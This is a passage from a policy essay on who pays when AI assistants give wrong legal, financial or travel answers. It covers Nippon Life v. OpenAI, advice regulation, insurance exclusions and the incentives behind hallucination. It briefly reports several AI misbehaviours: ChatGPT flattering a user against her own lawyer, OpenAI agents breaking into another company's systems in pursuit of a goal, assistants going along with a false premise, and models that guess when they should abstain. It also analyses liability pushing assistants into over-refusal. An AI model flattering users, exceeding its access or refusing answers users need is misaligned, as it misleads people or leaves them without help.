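On 15 May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT cannot practise law because it is software and has no legal knowledge or skill, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. OpenAI said that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that dealing with bad arguments was the job of the judge in her cases. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) adds that OpenAI thinks such complaints should be brought against the people who misuse ChatGPT.

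OpenAI also called ChatGPT a helpful research aid that improves access to justice. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, accuses the company of trying to benefit from two conflicting positions, since it praises ChatGPT's legal usefulness while describing it as a program that predicts words. The two positions are compatible up to a point, because a book of legal forms is also useful without understanding the law. Unlike a book of forms, though, ChatGPT can read a letter from someone's lawyer and say that the lawyer is manipulating her.

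The timing weakens the interference claim. Dela Torre wrote to her lawyer on 3 January 2025 about reopening the case, and by the insurer's account she began using ChatGPT for legal help on about 7 January. ChatGPT therefore did not give her the idea, though it may have made a hopeless plan much easier to carry out.

Nippon Life must also show that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intended her to break it. According to Kalish, Nippon Life replies that OpenAI monitors conversations and is responsible for how it trained the model. Nippon Life has also cited an OpenAI report on an incident in which AI agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal. The report may show that some OpenAI systems pursue goals, but it does not show that OpenAI had any goal concerning the Illinois disability settlement.

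The licensing claim does not depend on intent in the same way. Illinois has one statute on unlicensed people practicing law and another, from 1917, that bans corporations from providing legal services. Kalish thinks the 1917 statute fits OpenAI better and notes that Nippon Life did not use it. The case was pending when he wrote on 9 October 2026, and there was no sign of a ruling on OpenAI's motion by early December.

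### The user's own remedy

The claimant in this case is Dela Torre's opponent, the insurer that stopped her benefits, so the insurer would receive any money OpenAI has to pay. Dela Torre is not a party to the case, and the ban the insurer wants would leave her without the legal help she has been using.

Users can lose money this way. Pierga reports that a Missouri court ordered a man who represented himself to pay a $10,000 penalty for an appeal that cited cases invented by AI, and that a litigant in Michigan had to pay $2,900. Suppose a judge ordered Dela Torre to pay $10,000 for her filings. If a lawyer had written them, she could sue for malpractice and complain to the state's disciplinary commission. If she sued OpenAI, she would face the liability cap in its terms, and her loss would be purely financial.

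The Illinois statute on unlicensed practice lists actual damages among its remedies, so she could try the insurer's third claim herself. She might not have to prove that OpenAI had been careless, but she would still have to explain why she believed ChatGPT over her own lawyer, who had given her the right answer in writing. Someone who had no lawyer and missed a deadline because of ChatGPT would have a much better case.

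When Nippon Life sued, New York legislators were considering a bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. The bill might not cover an assistant that gives bad advice without claiming to be a lawyer.

A lawyer's client also has confidentiality, which an assistant's user may lose. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* describes two American rulings from February 2026. In New York, a judge refused to protect documents that a criminal defendant had produced with Claude, partly because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed disclosure to others. A Michigan judge protected the ChatGPT materials of a woman who was representing herself. Dela Torre was also representing herself, but she had uploaded a private letter from her lawyer.

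### Protection from bad advice and access to any advice

The case for applying licensing law to assistants is that people in legal trouble have difficulty judging advice and can lose a great deal by following bad advice. Kaplan thought the risks were close to their highest when someone was already being sued. Bad advice also harms others, such as Nippon Life, which spent money answering motions, and the judges who had to read them.

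The case against making assistants stop giving personal legal answers is that many people have no professional to turn to, and they would lose the correct answers along with the wrong ones. Pierga notes that in 2025 half of new cases in the federal appeals courts came from people without lawyers. The Institute for Justice (2025), which supports Upsolve, describes a huge shortfall of lawyers for people sued over debts. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people representing themselves. For most of these people, the realistic alternative to ChatGPT is a web search or nothing.

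Licensing keeps out cheap advisers as well as incompetent ones, so it has never been only about protecting clients. Kalish recounts that American states once let almost anyone practise law, and that lawyers later faced competition from companies doing legal work.

Dela Torre's story is a poor test of either side's argument. *Designed to Cross* calls her "in practical terms, unrepresented", but she had a lawyer who answered her within four days. If the insurer's account is right, ChatGPT persuaded her to ignore good advice, a fault more like the flattery Scott Winters complains of than a lack of legal knowledge.

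*Designed to Cross*, by the lawyer Eran Kahana, argues that the important boundary is between general information and a legal conclusion about one user's situation. In his view, a developer should be liable if it designs a system that foreseeably crosses that boundary without adequate controls. He would treat this as a product defect, so a court would examine OpenAI's design instead of whether ChatGPT "practised law", which he thinks is the wrong question for licensing law to focus on. For a safer design, he proposes built-in refusals that users can't talk their way around, a notice in each answer of what the system doesn't know about the relevant court, and outside vetting before release.

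This would give courts a standard that applies to more than one conversation, but Illinois courts generally don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses such as legal fees. Kahana's design would also make ChatGPT refuse to give legal conclusions about a user's situation. That would have blocked the most useful thing it could have told Dela Torre, which was that her lawyer seemed to be right, because a case dismissed with prejudice can rarely be reopened.

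The free-speech objection is that a state can't forbid a company to answer questions about the law. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that the US Constitution protects AI companies' output as it protects that of editors, and that without this protection officials could order assistants to avoid subjects the officials dislike. But it accepts that someone can support consumer protection rules for AI companies and still treat the output as protected speech.

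In Upsolve's case, an appeals court had already held that giving legal advice is speech but that New York's licensing law does not target any particular message. The state therefore only had to show that the law served an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. Kaplan found that the law met this test. The case has since returned to the appeals court, where the dispute is over whether New York needs evidence that Upsolve's advice harms anyone (Shapiro, in *Amicus Brief*).

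A few weeks after Kaplan's ruling, the US Supreme Court made this kind of regulation harder to defend by holding that a law restricting which viewpoints therapists may express to clients must pass the strictest constitutional test (Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chiles v. Salazar* (2026)). Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argues that the decision greatly reduces the power to limit what professionals say. Licensing laws are easier to defend than the therapy law because they stop unlicensed people from giving any individual advice, whatever its viewpoint. The free-speech objection seems strongest against the order Nippon Life wants, which would stop ChatGPT from giving legal help to anyone in Illinois, and weaker against damages for one user who lost money.

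### Wrong answers about money

In November 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? published a test of six AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, on 40 questions about money, law, health, consumer rights and travel. Experts marked the answers, and the overall scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity. The experts also gave marks for qualities such as clarity and usefulness, so the scores are not accuracy rates.

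The researchers put a deliberate mistake in one question, asking how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance when British savers can put only £20,000 a year into these tax-free accounts. ChatGPT and Copilot did not point out the error. A saver who followed their answers could have paid in too much and broken the tax rules. Correcting the user could have prevented this, but a system trained to be agreeable tends to go along with what the user says.

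Language models did even worse on American tax returns. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) gave them all the information needed for 51 simplified federal returns, and the best model calculated fewer than a third correctly. The models misread tax tables and misjudged eligibility for tax breaks. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Nashold and colleagues, 2025) tested models with search tools on 537 investment research questions about company filings and similar material, and the best answered 46.8% correctly. These questions reflect a financial analyst's work, so the result is weak evidence of how well an assistant answers an ordinary saver.

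Developers have since released much stronger models, so none of these percentages applies to a current assistant. The tests also didn't measure what people lost. The penalties that the two Romanian taxpayers paid are among the few documented losses.

### When a financial answer is regulated advice

In the United Kingdom, a business generally needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority to advise people on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment. Saying that shares have usually grown faster than cash is generic and needs no authorisation. Telling a 58-year-old woman to move her pension into a named fund because it suits her is a personal recommendation, the clearest case of regulated advice. Since April 2026, authorised firms have also been able to offer "targeted support", suggestions designed for a group of customers in similar circumstances.

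ChatGPT can easily recommend a specific fund as suitable for the user, but the FCA considers general-purpose AI tools to be outside its regulation. So the FCA's approach seems to depend more on a tool's purpose than on its output in one conversation.

If a bank's investment assistant recommends an unsuitable fund, the customer can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service free of charge. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable and can award more than £400,000. The decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it. The customer can also sue over a breach of the FCA's rules. If the bank has collapsed, a compensation scheme may pay up to £85,000.

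A ChatGPT user who loses the same amount has none of these. She could argue that OpenAI was giving regulated advice without authorisation, which is a crime. But the statute would mainly entitle her to get back what she had paid OpenAI, not her loss on the fund. She would do better to rely on OpenAI's contractual promise of reasonable skill and care.

The American rules make a similar distinction. Under a 1940 federal statute, an investment adviser is someone in the business of advising others about securities for payment, and most advisers must register with a federal or state regulator. In 1985 the US Supreme Court held that a newsletter publisher did not have to register, because his advice was the same for every subscriber. An assistant that recommends shares after asking about someone's age, savings and debts looks less like that newsletter. OpenAI could argue that it sells a general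 service and is not in the business of advising on securities.

Even if the user won that argument, it would help them less than in Britain. A registered adviser must act in the client's best interest, but the Supreme Court held in 1979 that clients can use the 1940 statute only to cancel the contract and recover their fees. Clients have no national ombudsman, and to recover their losses they must bring another claim, usually under state law, or go to arbitration.

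Many costly mistakes fall outside these rules. The ISA question was about a tax limit, so an answer that only got the limit wrong would not be regulated investment advice. People in the UK can give tax advice without a professional qualification, and in 2014 a US federal appeals court stopped the tax authority from making paid tax preparers pass an exam. Applying financial licensing law to assistants would therefore do little for people like the Romanian taxpayers.

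### Garfield AI and the Utah pilots

Some AI services have sought official approval. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority announced that it had authorised Garfield AI, an English law firm that uses a language model to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The firm advertised a first reminder letter for £2, far less than solicitors normally charge.

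The regulator's conditions address the kind of errors that appear in Dela Torre's filings. Garfield's system can't propose case law, an area where the regulator thought hallucination especially likely, and it takes no step without the client's approval. Named solicitors remain accountable for its work. Philip Young, a founder, at first checked all its output himself and planned to move to checking samples. If Garfield sends a claim to the wrong address, the client can sue the firm, which must carry insurance. Individuals and very small businesses can also complain to the Legal Ombudsman.

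Utah has taken a similar approach to medicine, where a wrong answer can injure someone. On 5 October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of skin treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The state had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines for people with chronic conditions.

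If the physicians reviewed 500 patients and found no serious mistake, Utah could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about six in every thousand patients. That rate may be acceptable for acne creams, which rarely do lasting harm, but it would be far too high for a drug like the lamotrigine that Bowen Wan was taking. Utah would need to review many more patients before relaxing supervision of such drugs.

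Garfield and Nolla can accept these conditions because each does one narrow job that a regulator can examine in advance. Nobody could examine ChatGPT in the same way for every legal and medical question it might receive. But a narrow service turns most people away. Garfield would not have taken Dela Torre's disability claim, and someone it rejects can still ask ChatGPT the same question.

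## Making a claim, proving it and getting paid

Garfield AI's customers are businesses struggling to collect debts. A person misled by a chatbot is in a harder position, because they must first prove that the company owes them anything. Many people with a good claim never bring one, and some who win can't collect.

### What the user would have done otherwise

A claimant has to prove that the wrong answer caused the loss. A court tests this by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the wrong answer. An AI assistant could instead have given the correct answer or replied "I don't know", so there are two possible comparisons.

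It often makes no difference whether a wrong answer is compared with the right answer or with "I don't know". If ChatGPT had told Mark Pollard that he needed a visa for Chile, he would presumably have applied for one. If it had said it wasn't sure, he would probably have asked the consulate and then applied. But suppose a tenant with nobody else to ask is given the wrong deadline for defending an eviction claim. The right date would have let her defend the claim, while "I don't know" might have left her just as late. An adviser hired to find the date would owe her for the resulting loss, but a company that only had to avoid misleading her could argue that she would have missed the deadline anyway.

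The timing of the question also matters. If Pollard had asked the night before his flight, when it was too late to get a visa, the correct answer would have spared him a trip to the airport, but he would still have missed the conference.

Claimants can always say afterwards that they would have acted differently, so courts look at what they did at the time. Christopher Rivers, who decided Moffatt v. Air Canada, believed that Moffatt would not have flown at full fare, noting that Moffatt had looked into bereavement fares beforehand and then pursued the refund as the chatbot described.

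Inland Fireworks can easily show that it would have used the right email address, since it sent its application to the wrong one a day early. The commission's likely decision is much less certain. In a 1994 case about misleading conduct, Australia's High Court held that a claimant who loses a commercial opportunity can recover its value in proportion to the chance of success. If a court applied that approach and gave Inland Fireworks a 30% chance of saving the full $180,000, the lost hearing would be worth $54,000. In most American states, however, a client who sues a lawyer over a lost case must show that the case would more likely than not have succeeded, so a client with a 30% chance would recover nothing.

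### Screenshots and chat logs

Moffatt's best evidence was the screenshot. Three days after Moffatt emailed it to Air Canada, the airline admitted the problem. Without the screenshot, the case would have depended on Moffatt's memory of the conversation, unless the airline produced its own record.

Someone who uses a company's chatbot often loses the conversation when the window closes, though the company or its supplier may keep a log. ChatGPT users can normally reread and export their past conversations. But a user who deletes a chat may lose the evidence, since OpenAI's usual policy is to erase deleted conversations within 30 days.

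Asking an AI assistant the same question again may not reproduce its advice, so it is a poor substitute for a record of the original conversation. A language model usually generates text partly at random, so its answer can differ a minute later. The answer also depends on earlier messages, any stored information about the user, and what the search tool found that day. The developer may also have replaced the model, as OpenAI says it did with the version Sam Nelson used.

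Asking an assistant the same question many times can show how often it makes a mistake. If a claimant's expert asks a chatbot the same question 200 times and gets the wrong rule in 60 answers, it is easy to believe that the claimant got it once. If all 200 answers are right, the true error rate is probably below 1.5%, but a chatbot with thousands of customers could still have given one of them a wrong answer.

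Screenshots can also mislead, because a claimant can crop out a warning or a leading prompt like the instructions Chris Bakke gave the Chevrolet chatbot. The full log is fairer to both sides because it shows what the user asked and whether the assistant expressed any doubt.

If the company has the log and doesn't produce it, an adjudicator may draw an adverse inference, as Rivers did over the bereavement fare, and assume that the log would have hurt the company's case. The Civil Resolution Tribunal allows this only when a party has no sufficient explanation, and a company might explain that it routinely deletes logs after a month. The test is stricter in American federal courts, where since 2015 a judge can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to deprive its opponent of them. A user who discovers a costly mistake should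 therefore ask the company in writing to keep the log, because the company will then find it much harder to explain a deletion.

Air Canada also argued that the terms of its tariff protected it, but it lost this possible defence because it didn't provide a copy of them. Rivers called the airline a "sophisticated litigant" that should have known it had to prove what the contract said.

A European claimant can't use the new product liability rules to obtain a log if the loss is purely financial.

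### Where to take a claim

A small case can be simple. Moffatt's involved no lawyer and no hearing, and the tribunal could accept evidence that a court might have excluded. The decision still came 15 months after the flights. If Air Canada had refused to pay, Moffatt could have filed the order with the Provincial Court and enforced it like a court judgment.

| Route | Cost to the user | Time | Size of claim | Is the result published? |
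|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-claims tribunal (British Columbia) | C$125 for Moffatt, which the airline had to repay | 15 months from flight to decision for Moffatt | Up to C$5,000 | Yes |
| Ombudsman (UK financial services) | Free | Usually months | Awards of more than £400,000 possible | Final decisions are, without the customer's name |
| Consumer arbitration (US) | Usually a limited filing fee | Usually months | Any, subject to the contract's cap | Rarely in full |
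| Class action (US) | Usually nothing in advance; lawyers take a share | Usually years | Best for many similar losses | Yes, but most cases settle |
| Refund ordered by a regulator | Free | Often years | Often limited to the price paid | Yes |

An ombudsman is the best of these options for most consumers, but ChatGPT users can't take a complaint about a financial answer to one. Many of them can use arbitration, but an award that stays private doesn't help the next person with the same complaint. Moffatt's case, by contrast, can be cited by other claimants, although it binds no court.

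A class action would suit the customers of an airline whose chatbot gave everyone the same wrong refund rule. ChatGPT's users get different answers and rely on them for different reasons, so a court might have to examine each claim separately. Winning a class action also doesn't guarantee that everyone gets paid. A 2019 Federal Trade Commission study of class-action settlements found that in the typical case only 9% of the people who received a notice submitted a claim.

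If the company's records show whom the chatbot misled, regulators can avoid that problem by ordering the company to pay those customers without waiting for them to apply. But some regulators have limited power to obtain refunds. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the FTC could not use its main court procedure to get money back for consumers, which leaves it with slower routes and settlements like DoNotPay's.

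### The share of the harm that companies pay

Most small losses never reach any of these places. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2026) gives the example of a passenger whose airline won't refund a cancelled $50 flight. Legal advice would cost the passenger $500, while each extra case costs the airline only $10, so the passenger will probably accept a poor settlement or give up. A $10 AI legal service could make the claim worthwhile. But if that service gives bad advice, the passenger needs legal help again to sue its provider, and people often use such services because they can't afford a lawyer.

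Other people never find out that the answer was wrong. If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she has no right to a refund, she may believe it.

Suppose an airline's chatbot misleads 200 customers, and each loses C$650, about as much as Moffatt did. If only one of them claims and wins, the airline pays C$650 of the C$130,000 lost. That is 0.5% of the harm, or C$3.25 for each wrong answer. The one-in-200 rate is an assumption, because nobody has measured the real one.

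The airline therefore has little incentive to prevent mistakes. If better testing cost C$20 for each wrong answer it prevented, customers would save C$650 per answer, but the airline would save only C$3.25 in compensation and end up C$16.75 worse off. Bad publicity, staff time and regulators' fines can change that calculation. Robert Brown and Zack Giacomelli both got their money after journalists took an interest, but few customers can get that kind of attention.

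One way to make the company bear the full cost of the harm is to multiply the damages. If a proportion q of the people harmed receive compensation, each of them has to receive 1/q times their loss. If one in 200 receives compensation, that is 200 times their loss.

| Multiple of the loss | Payment to the one successful customer | Airline's cost per wrong answer | Share of the harm it bears |
|---|---|---|---|
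| 1 | C$650 | C$3.25 | 0.5% |
| 3 | C$1,950 | C$9.75 | 1.5% |
| 10 | C$6,500 | C$32.50 | 5% |
| 200 | C$130,000 | C$650 | 100% |

Some American consumer statutes allow triple damages. To recover more, a claimant usually needs punitive damages, which courts award to punish especially bad conduct. Ordinary carelessness is not enough, and Canadian courts award punitive damages only in exceptional cases.

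The US Supreme Court has also limited the size of punitive damages, saying in 2003 that they would rarely be constitutional at ten or more times the compensation. The multiple of ten in the table is the compensation plus punitive damages of nine times the loss. In 2007 the court held that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who are not part of the case. The multiple of 200 would do that, because the airline would also be paying for the 199 customers who didn't sue.

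Courts occasionally allow higher punitive damages when a loss is small and easy to hide. In 2003 a federal appeals court upheld $186,000 in punitive damages, on top of $5,000 in compensation, for each of two motel guests bitten by bedbugs. But the motel's managers had known about the bedbugs and kept renting out rooms, which is much worse than failing to notice a chatbot's mistake.

Even without these rules, the right multiple would be hard to find. If a customer who lost C$650 could receive C$130,000, far more than one customer in 200 would claim, and the airline would pay much more than the harm it had caused. To set the multiple, a court would have to predict how many people would claim under the new rule.

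### Contracts between deployers and developers

When a customer wins a claim against a deployer, the deployer may want the developer to share the cost. It could rely on an indemnity, which is a promise to reimburse someone for a claim against them. But the main developers' promises to defend business customers over copyright don't extend to harms such as injury or defamation, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

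According to the report, OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability for most other claims to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other developers offer similar terms. Suppose a travel agency pays $3,000 a year for a model to run its chatbot, which misleads 40 customers who lose $500 each. If they all claim, the agency owes $20,000 and can recover at most $3,000 from the developer. To recover anything, the agency must show that the developer broke the contract, which is difficult when the contract doesn't promise any level of accuracy.

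Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* make the business customer responsible for deciding whether Claude's answers suit its purpose and whether a person should review them. The customer must also tell its users not to rely on factual claims without checking them. This is awkward for an airline that uses Claude in its chatbot, because courts may treat the chatbot's answers as the airline's own and reject the excuse that customers should have checked them.

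Large companies can sometimes negotiate, but the think tank CSIS reports that even they often accept terms they would refuse from other suppliers, because only a few companies sell the most capable models. CSIS partly defends the developers, arguing that a developer that can't estimate its own risk can hardly take on its customers' risk as well.

### Insurance and the new exclusions

Liability insurance pays what a business owes to other people, and usually its legal costs too. Most older policies don't mention AI, so insurers may have to pay for its mistakes. They call this "silent" cover. Lyons (2026) writes in *Arising Out of AI?* that policies are starting to mention AI explicitly. Insurers have little experience of such losses to base their prices on, and one faulty AI system can lead to thousands of identical claims at once.

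Verisk, whose subsidiary ISO drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, if they arise out of generative AI. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage caused by a company's products or completed work, according to Verisk's description in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big "I", an association of American insurance agents, explains that the definition of generative AI covers any trained system that can create content or responses.

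These exclusions matter if a clinic's chatbot gives advice that injures a patient, but much less for a loss like Moffatt's, because the general liability policies they modify don't normally cover purely financial loss. A business usually insures against such losses with an errors and omissions policy, which covers mistakes in its services.

The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote its own exclusion for errors and omissions policies, among others. It removes cover for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A customer who sues over a chatbot's answer has to allege that a chatbot gave it, and under this wording that allegation alone could give the insurer a reason not to pay. If the business can't pay the damages itself, the customer may win the case but receive nothing.

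It is unclear how common these gaps will become. CSIS cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related losses. But approval only lets an insurer use an exclusion, and AIG, which applied for one, said it had no current plans to use it. In July, a Verisk vice president who had helped write the standard exclusions told Insurance Journal he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

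Insurers may also exclude multiplied damages. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) describes another standard exclusion, proposed for January 2026, for "multiple, exemplary or punitive damages". A company whose policy had that exclusion would have to pay such damages itself. That would give it more reason to be careful, but the claimant could collect the damages only if the company had enough money.

Developers also have trouble buying enough cover. CSIS cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, far less than the multibillion-dollar claims it could face. Insurance works best when losses are independent, so that many customers' premiums pay for a few customers' losses. If thousands of businesses use the same model, a single fault could lead them all to claim at once.

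### Policies written for AI errors

Some insurers now sell separate policies for AI. Armilla, a start-up that sells cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, says its policy pays legal costs and liabilities when AI fails, including through hallucinations (Armilla, 2025). *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a Financial Times article that Armilla republished, reports that one mistake isn't enough for a payout, because the AI must also have performed worse, in the insurer's judgment, than the insurer initially expected.

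Armilla's policy could pay if a chatbot that used to be right 95% of the time fell to 85%. If the chatbot stayed at 95%, it would still give 500 wrong answers in every 10,000, and the company using it would have to pay any resulting claims itself. Armilla said its policy would have covered Air Canada's loss if the chatbot had done worse than expected. But the airline's chatbot may have given the misleading answer from the beginning, in which case its performance would not have fallen.

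Older technology policies may cover a single error but pay very little for it. A broker quoted in the same article said a policy covering losses up to $5 million might pay no more than $25,000 for losses involving AI. That would be many times what Moffatt claimed, but not enough to cover 200 similar claims.

Testudo, another specialist, announced cover that comes closer to what a misled customer needs. According to Big "I", the risks covered include a third party's financial loss from negligent misstatements in AI output. The policy is for businesses that use other companies' AI, such as a shop with a support chatbot, not for the developers.

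Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a policy that will be available to smaller American businesses from 1 January 2027. The policy counts inaccurate output as an "AI Incident" and may pay the cost of correcting a wrong answer and notifying the people who received it, which could prevent losses if they haven't yet acted on it. According to the announcement, it may also cover claims for injury or property damage from relying on an AI answer. The announcement doesn't list ordinary customers' financial losses, although it mentions "consumer redress" in proceedings brought by regulators. A customer who lost C$650 might therefore have a better chance of payment from Cowbell if a regulator took up the case.

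### Paying users without proof of fault

All of these policies protect the business, so a user normally has to show that the business is liable before the insurer pays. Amir and colleagues propose instead that providers of AI legal services buy insurance before offering the service. A user harmed by a wrong answer would then claim directly from the insurer, without proving that the provider had been careless. Money would be available even if the provider was a small start-up with few assets.

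The insurance would first cover errors that are easy to identify, such as missed filing deadlines and claims filed in the wrong court, and could later extend to legal analysis. In the proposal's example, an error causes a court to dismiss a $5,000 small claim. The insurer pays the user the full amount, and the provider contributes a $1,000 deductible. If every affected user claimed, the provider would directly bear 20% of the losses, 40 times the share in the airline example. It would also pay premiums, which would rise if it made more errors than expected.

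The payout in the example is too high. A $5,000 claim with a 40% chance of success is worth about $2,000, so a user who received the full $5,000 would gain from the mistake. The insurer would need to estimate the chance of winning, or pay a fixed proportion of the claim to avoid arguing about it. It would also have to decide whether the AI's error caused the dismissal, even though the user would not have to prove fault. That is fairly easy to decide when the assistant gave the wrong deadline.

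Premiums may not improve accuracy as much as Amir and colleagues hope. Research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, described by CSIS, found that insurers selling cover against hacking competed on price and did little to make their customers more secure. An insurer can charge careless providers more only if it can measure how careless they are.

A no-fault compensation fund would also remove the individual insurer. Companies would pay a levy into a common fund, and anyone with a covered loss could claim from it without identifying who was at fault. New Zealand has covered accidental injuries this way since 1974, and in return injured people generally can't sue for compensation. The United States has a fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax on each dose. If an injury listed in a published table begins within a set time after vaccination, the vaccine is presumed to have caused it.

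A fund for AI advice could use a similar table of simple, checkable errors, such as wrong filing addresses and visa rules. If one conversation in 10,000 caused a C$650 loss, a levy of 6.5 cents per conversation would cover all the compensation, but not the fund's running costs. A flat levy would charge companies the same rate however accurate their assistants were, so the fund would need to adjust each company's rate to its record. It would also need access to the conversation logs, because otherwise anyone who had missed a deadline could blame an assistant.

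Neither arrangement would easily handle a fault that misled millions of people at once. For losses on that scale, CSIS proposes that the US government back private insurers, as it has for nuclear accidents since 1957. Officials can easily tell which reactor failed, but an AI fault might cause losses at thousands of unrelated businesses, and officials would first have to decide whether those losses all came from the same model.

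## How liability changes what a model should answer

Damages, insurance premiums and levies all make wrong answers cost the company money. The company can reduce that cost by making its assistant more accurate, which helps users, or by having it answer fewer questions, which may hurt them.

### Why models guess

Developers already train models under a scoring system that resembles a law with no liability for mistakes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), three of the four of whom worked at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this system causes much of the hallucination in language models.

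"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that a model would get some facts wrong after the first stage of training, when it learns from a huge collection of text, even if every sentence in that text were true. This is because some facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the paper predicts that the model will be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays at this stage. The model rarely misses a country's capital, which appears many times. The filing address of an Australian commission is probably more like a birthday than a capital.

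Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, a model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and zero by abstaining. Guessing therefore scores better on average, however small the chance of being right. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of their paper, adds that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

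Caution can lower a model's score on such a test. In their follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. With Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% of the questions to 9%, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%. A company that competes on accuracy scores would have a reason to leave the precaution out. The paper shows that this incentive exists but doesn't measure how strongly it shapes training.

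### When answering pays

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it must be before it answers. Call this level t. A right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Putting both terms over 1 − t gives (p − pt − t + pt)/(1 − t), which simplifies to (p − t)/(1 − t). This is positive only when p > t, so to maximize its expected score, a model should answer only when its confidence is greater than t.

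For example, a level of 0.75 means a penalty of 3 (the 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2). At 80% confidence, a model's expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain.

Liability can take the place of the penalty. Suppose a company gains b from a right answer, perhaps in saved staff time or a satisfied customer. A wrong answer costs the user d, and the company expects to pay a share q of that loss. Answering pays when pb is greater than (1 − p)qd, which rearranges to:

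p > qd/(b + qd)

Suppose a wrong answer costs the customer C$650, about what Moffatt lost, and a right answer earns the company C$1. If the company never pays for the loss, the threshold is 0 and the assistant should answer everything. If it pays 0.5% of the loss on average, as assumed earlier for an airline pursued by one in 200 misled customers, the threshold is 3.25/4.25, or about 0.76. If it pays the full loss, the threshold is 650/651, or about 0.998.

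By contrast, if a right answer is worth C$650 to the user and a wrong one costs her C$650, she gains on average whenever the assistant is more than 50% likely to be right.

Suppose the assistant is asked 10,000 questions. It has a 99.9% chance of being right on each of 5,000 of them, 90% on 3,000, 60% on 1,000 and 20% on the last 1,000. These numbers, like the C$1, are invented for illustration.

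| What sets the threshold | Threshold | Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Net gain to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company pays nothing | 0 | 10,000 | 8,495 | 1,505 | C$4.54 million |
| Company pays 0.5% of losses | 0.76 | 8,000 | 7,695 | 305 | C$4.80 million |
| Users' own interest | 0.5 | 9,000 | 8,295 | 705 | C$4.93 million |
| Company pays all losses | 0.998 | 5,000 | 4,995 | 5 | C$3.24 million |

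The last column leaves out compensation, which only moves money from the company to users. Full liability produces the most accurate answers, with 99.9% of them right, but half the questions get no answer. In this example, users do worse under full liability than if the company paid no compensation. The company bears the whole loss from a wrong answer but receives only C$1 of the C$651 that a right answer is worth to it and the user combined, so it refuses questions the user would want it to attempt.

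The example assumes that a user who gets no answer has nowhere else to look, but Inland Fireworks could have found the commission's email address in a minute. If a right answer saves the user only C$1 worth of time, her own threshold is also 650/651, and full liability makes the assistant exactly as cautious as she would want. Too many refusals mainly harm people like the tenant, who has nobody else to ask about her eviction deadline.

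Liability can also give a company a reason to improve its assistant's answers. Suppose a ten-cent lookup raises the chance of being right from 90% to 99%. A company that never pays for mistakes gains nine cents from the lookup, so it skips it. If the company pays 0.5% of losses, the lookup is worth about 38 cents, so the company uses it. Under full liability the company skips it again, because 99% is still below the threshold for answering and the assistant would refuse either way. The company would buy a lookup that raised the chance to 99.9%.

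### Charging for answers and stating confidence

Letting the company charge for each answer is one way to reduce refusals under full liability. A fee of C$5.51 would cover its expected cost on a question where the assistant is 99% sure, and C$64.10 would cover it at 90%. The user would in effect be buying insurance with the answer. Even at 90%, the fee would be a good deal for her, since she would receive either an answer worth C$650 or C$650 in compensation.

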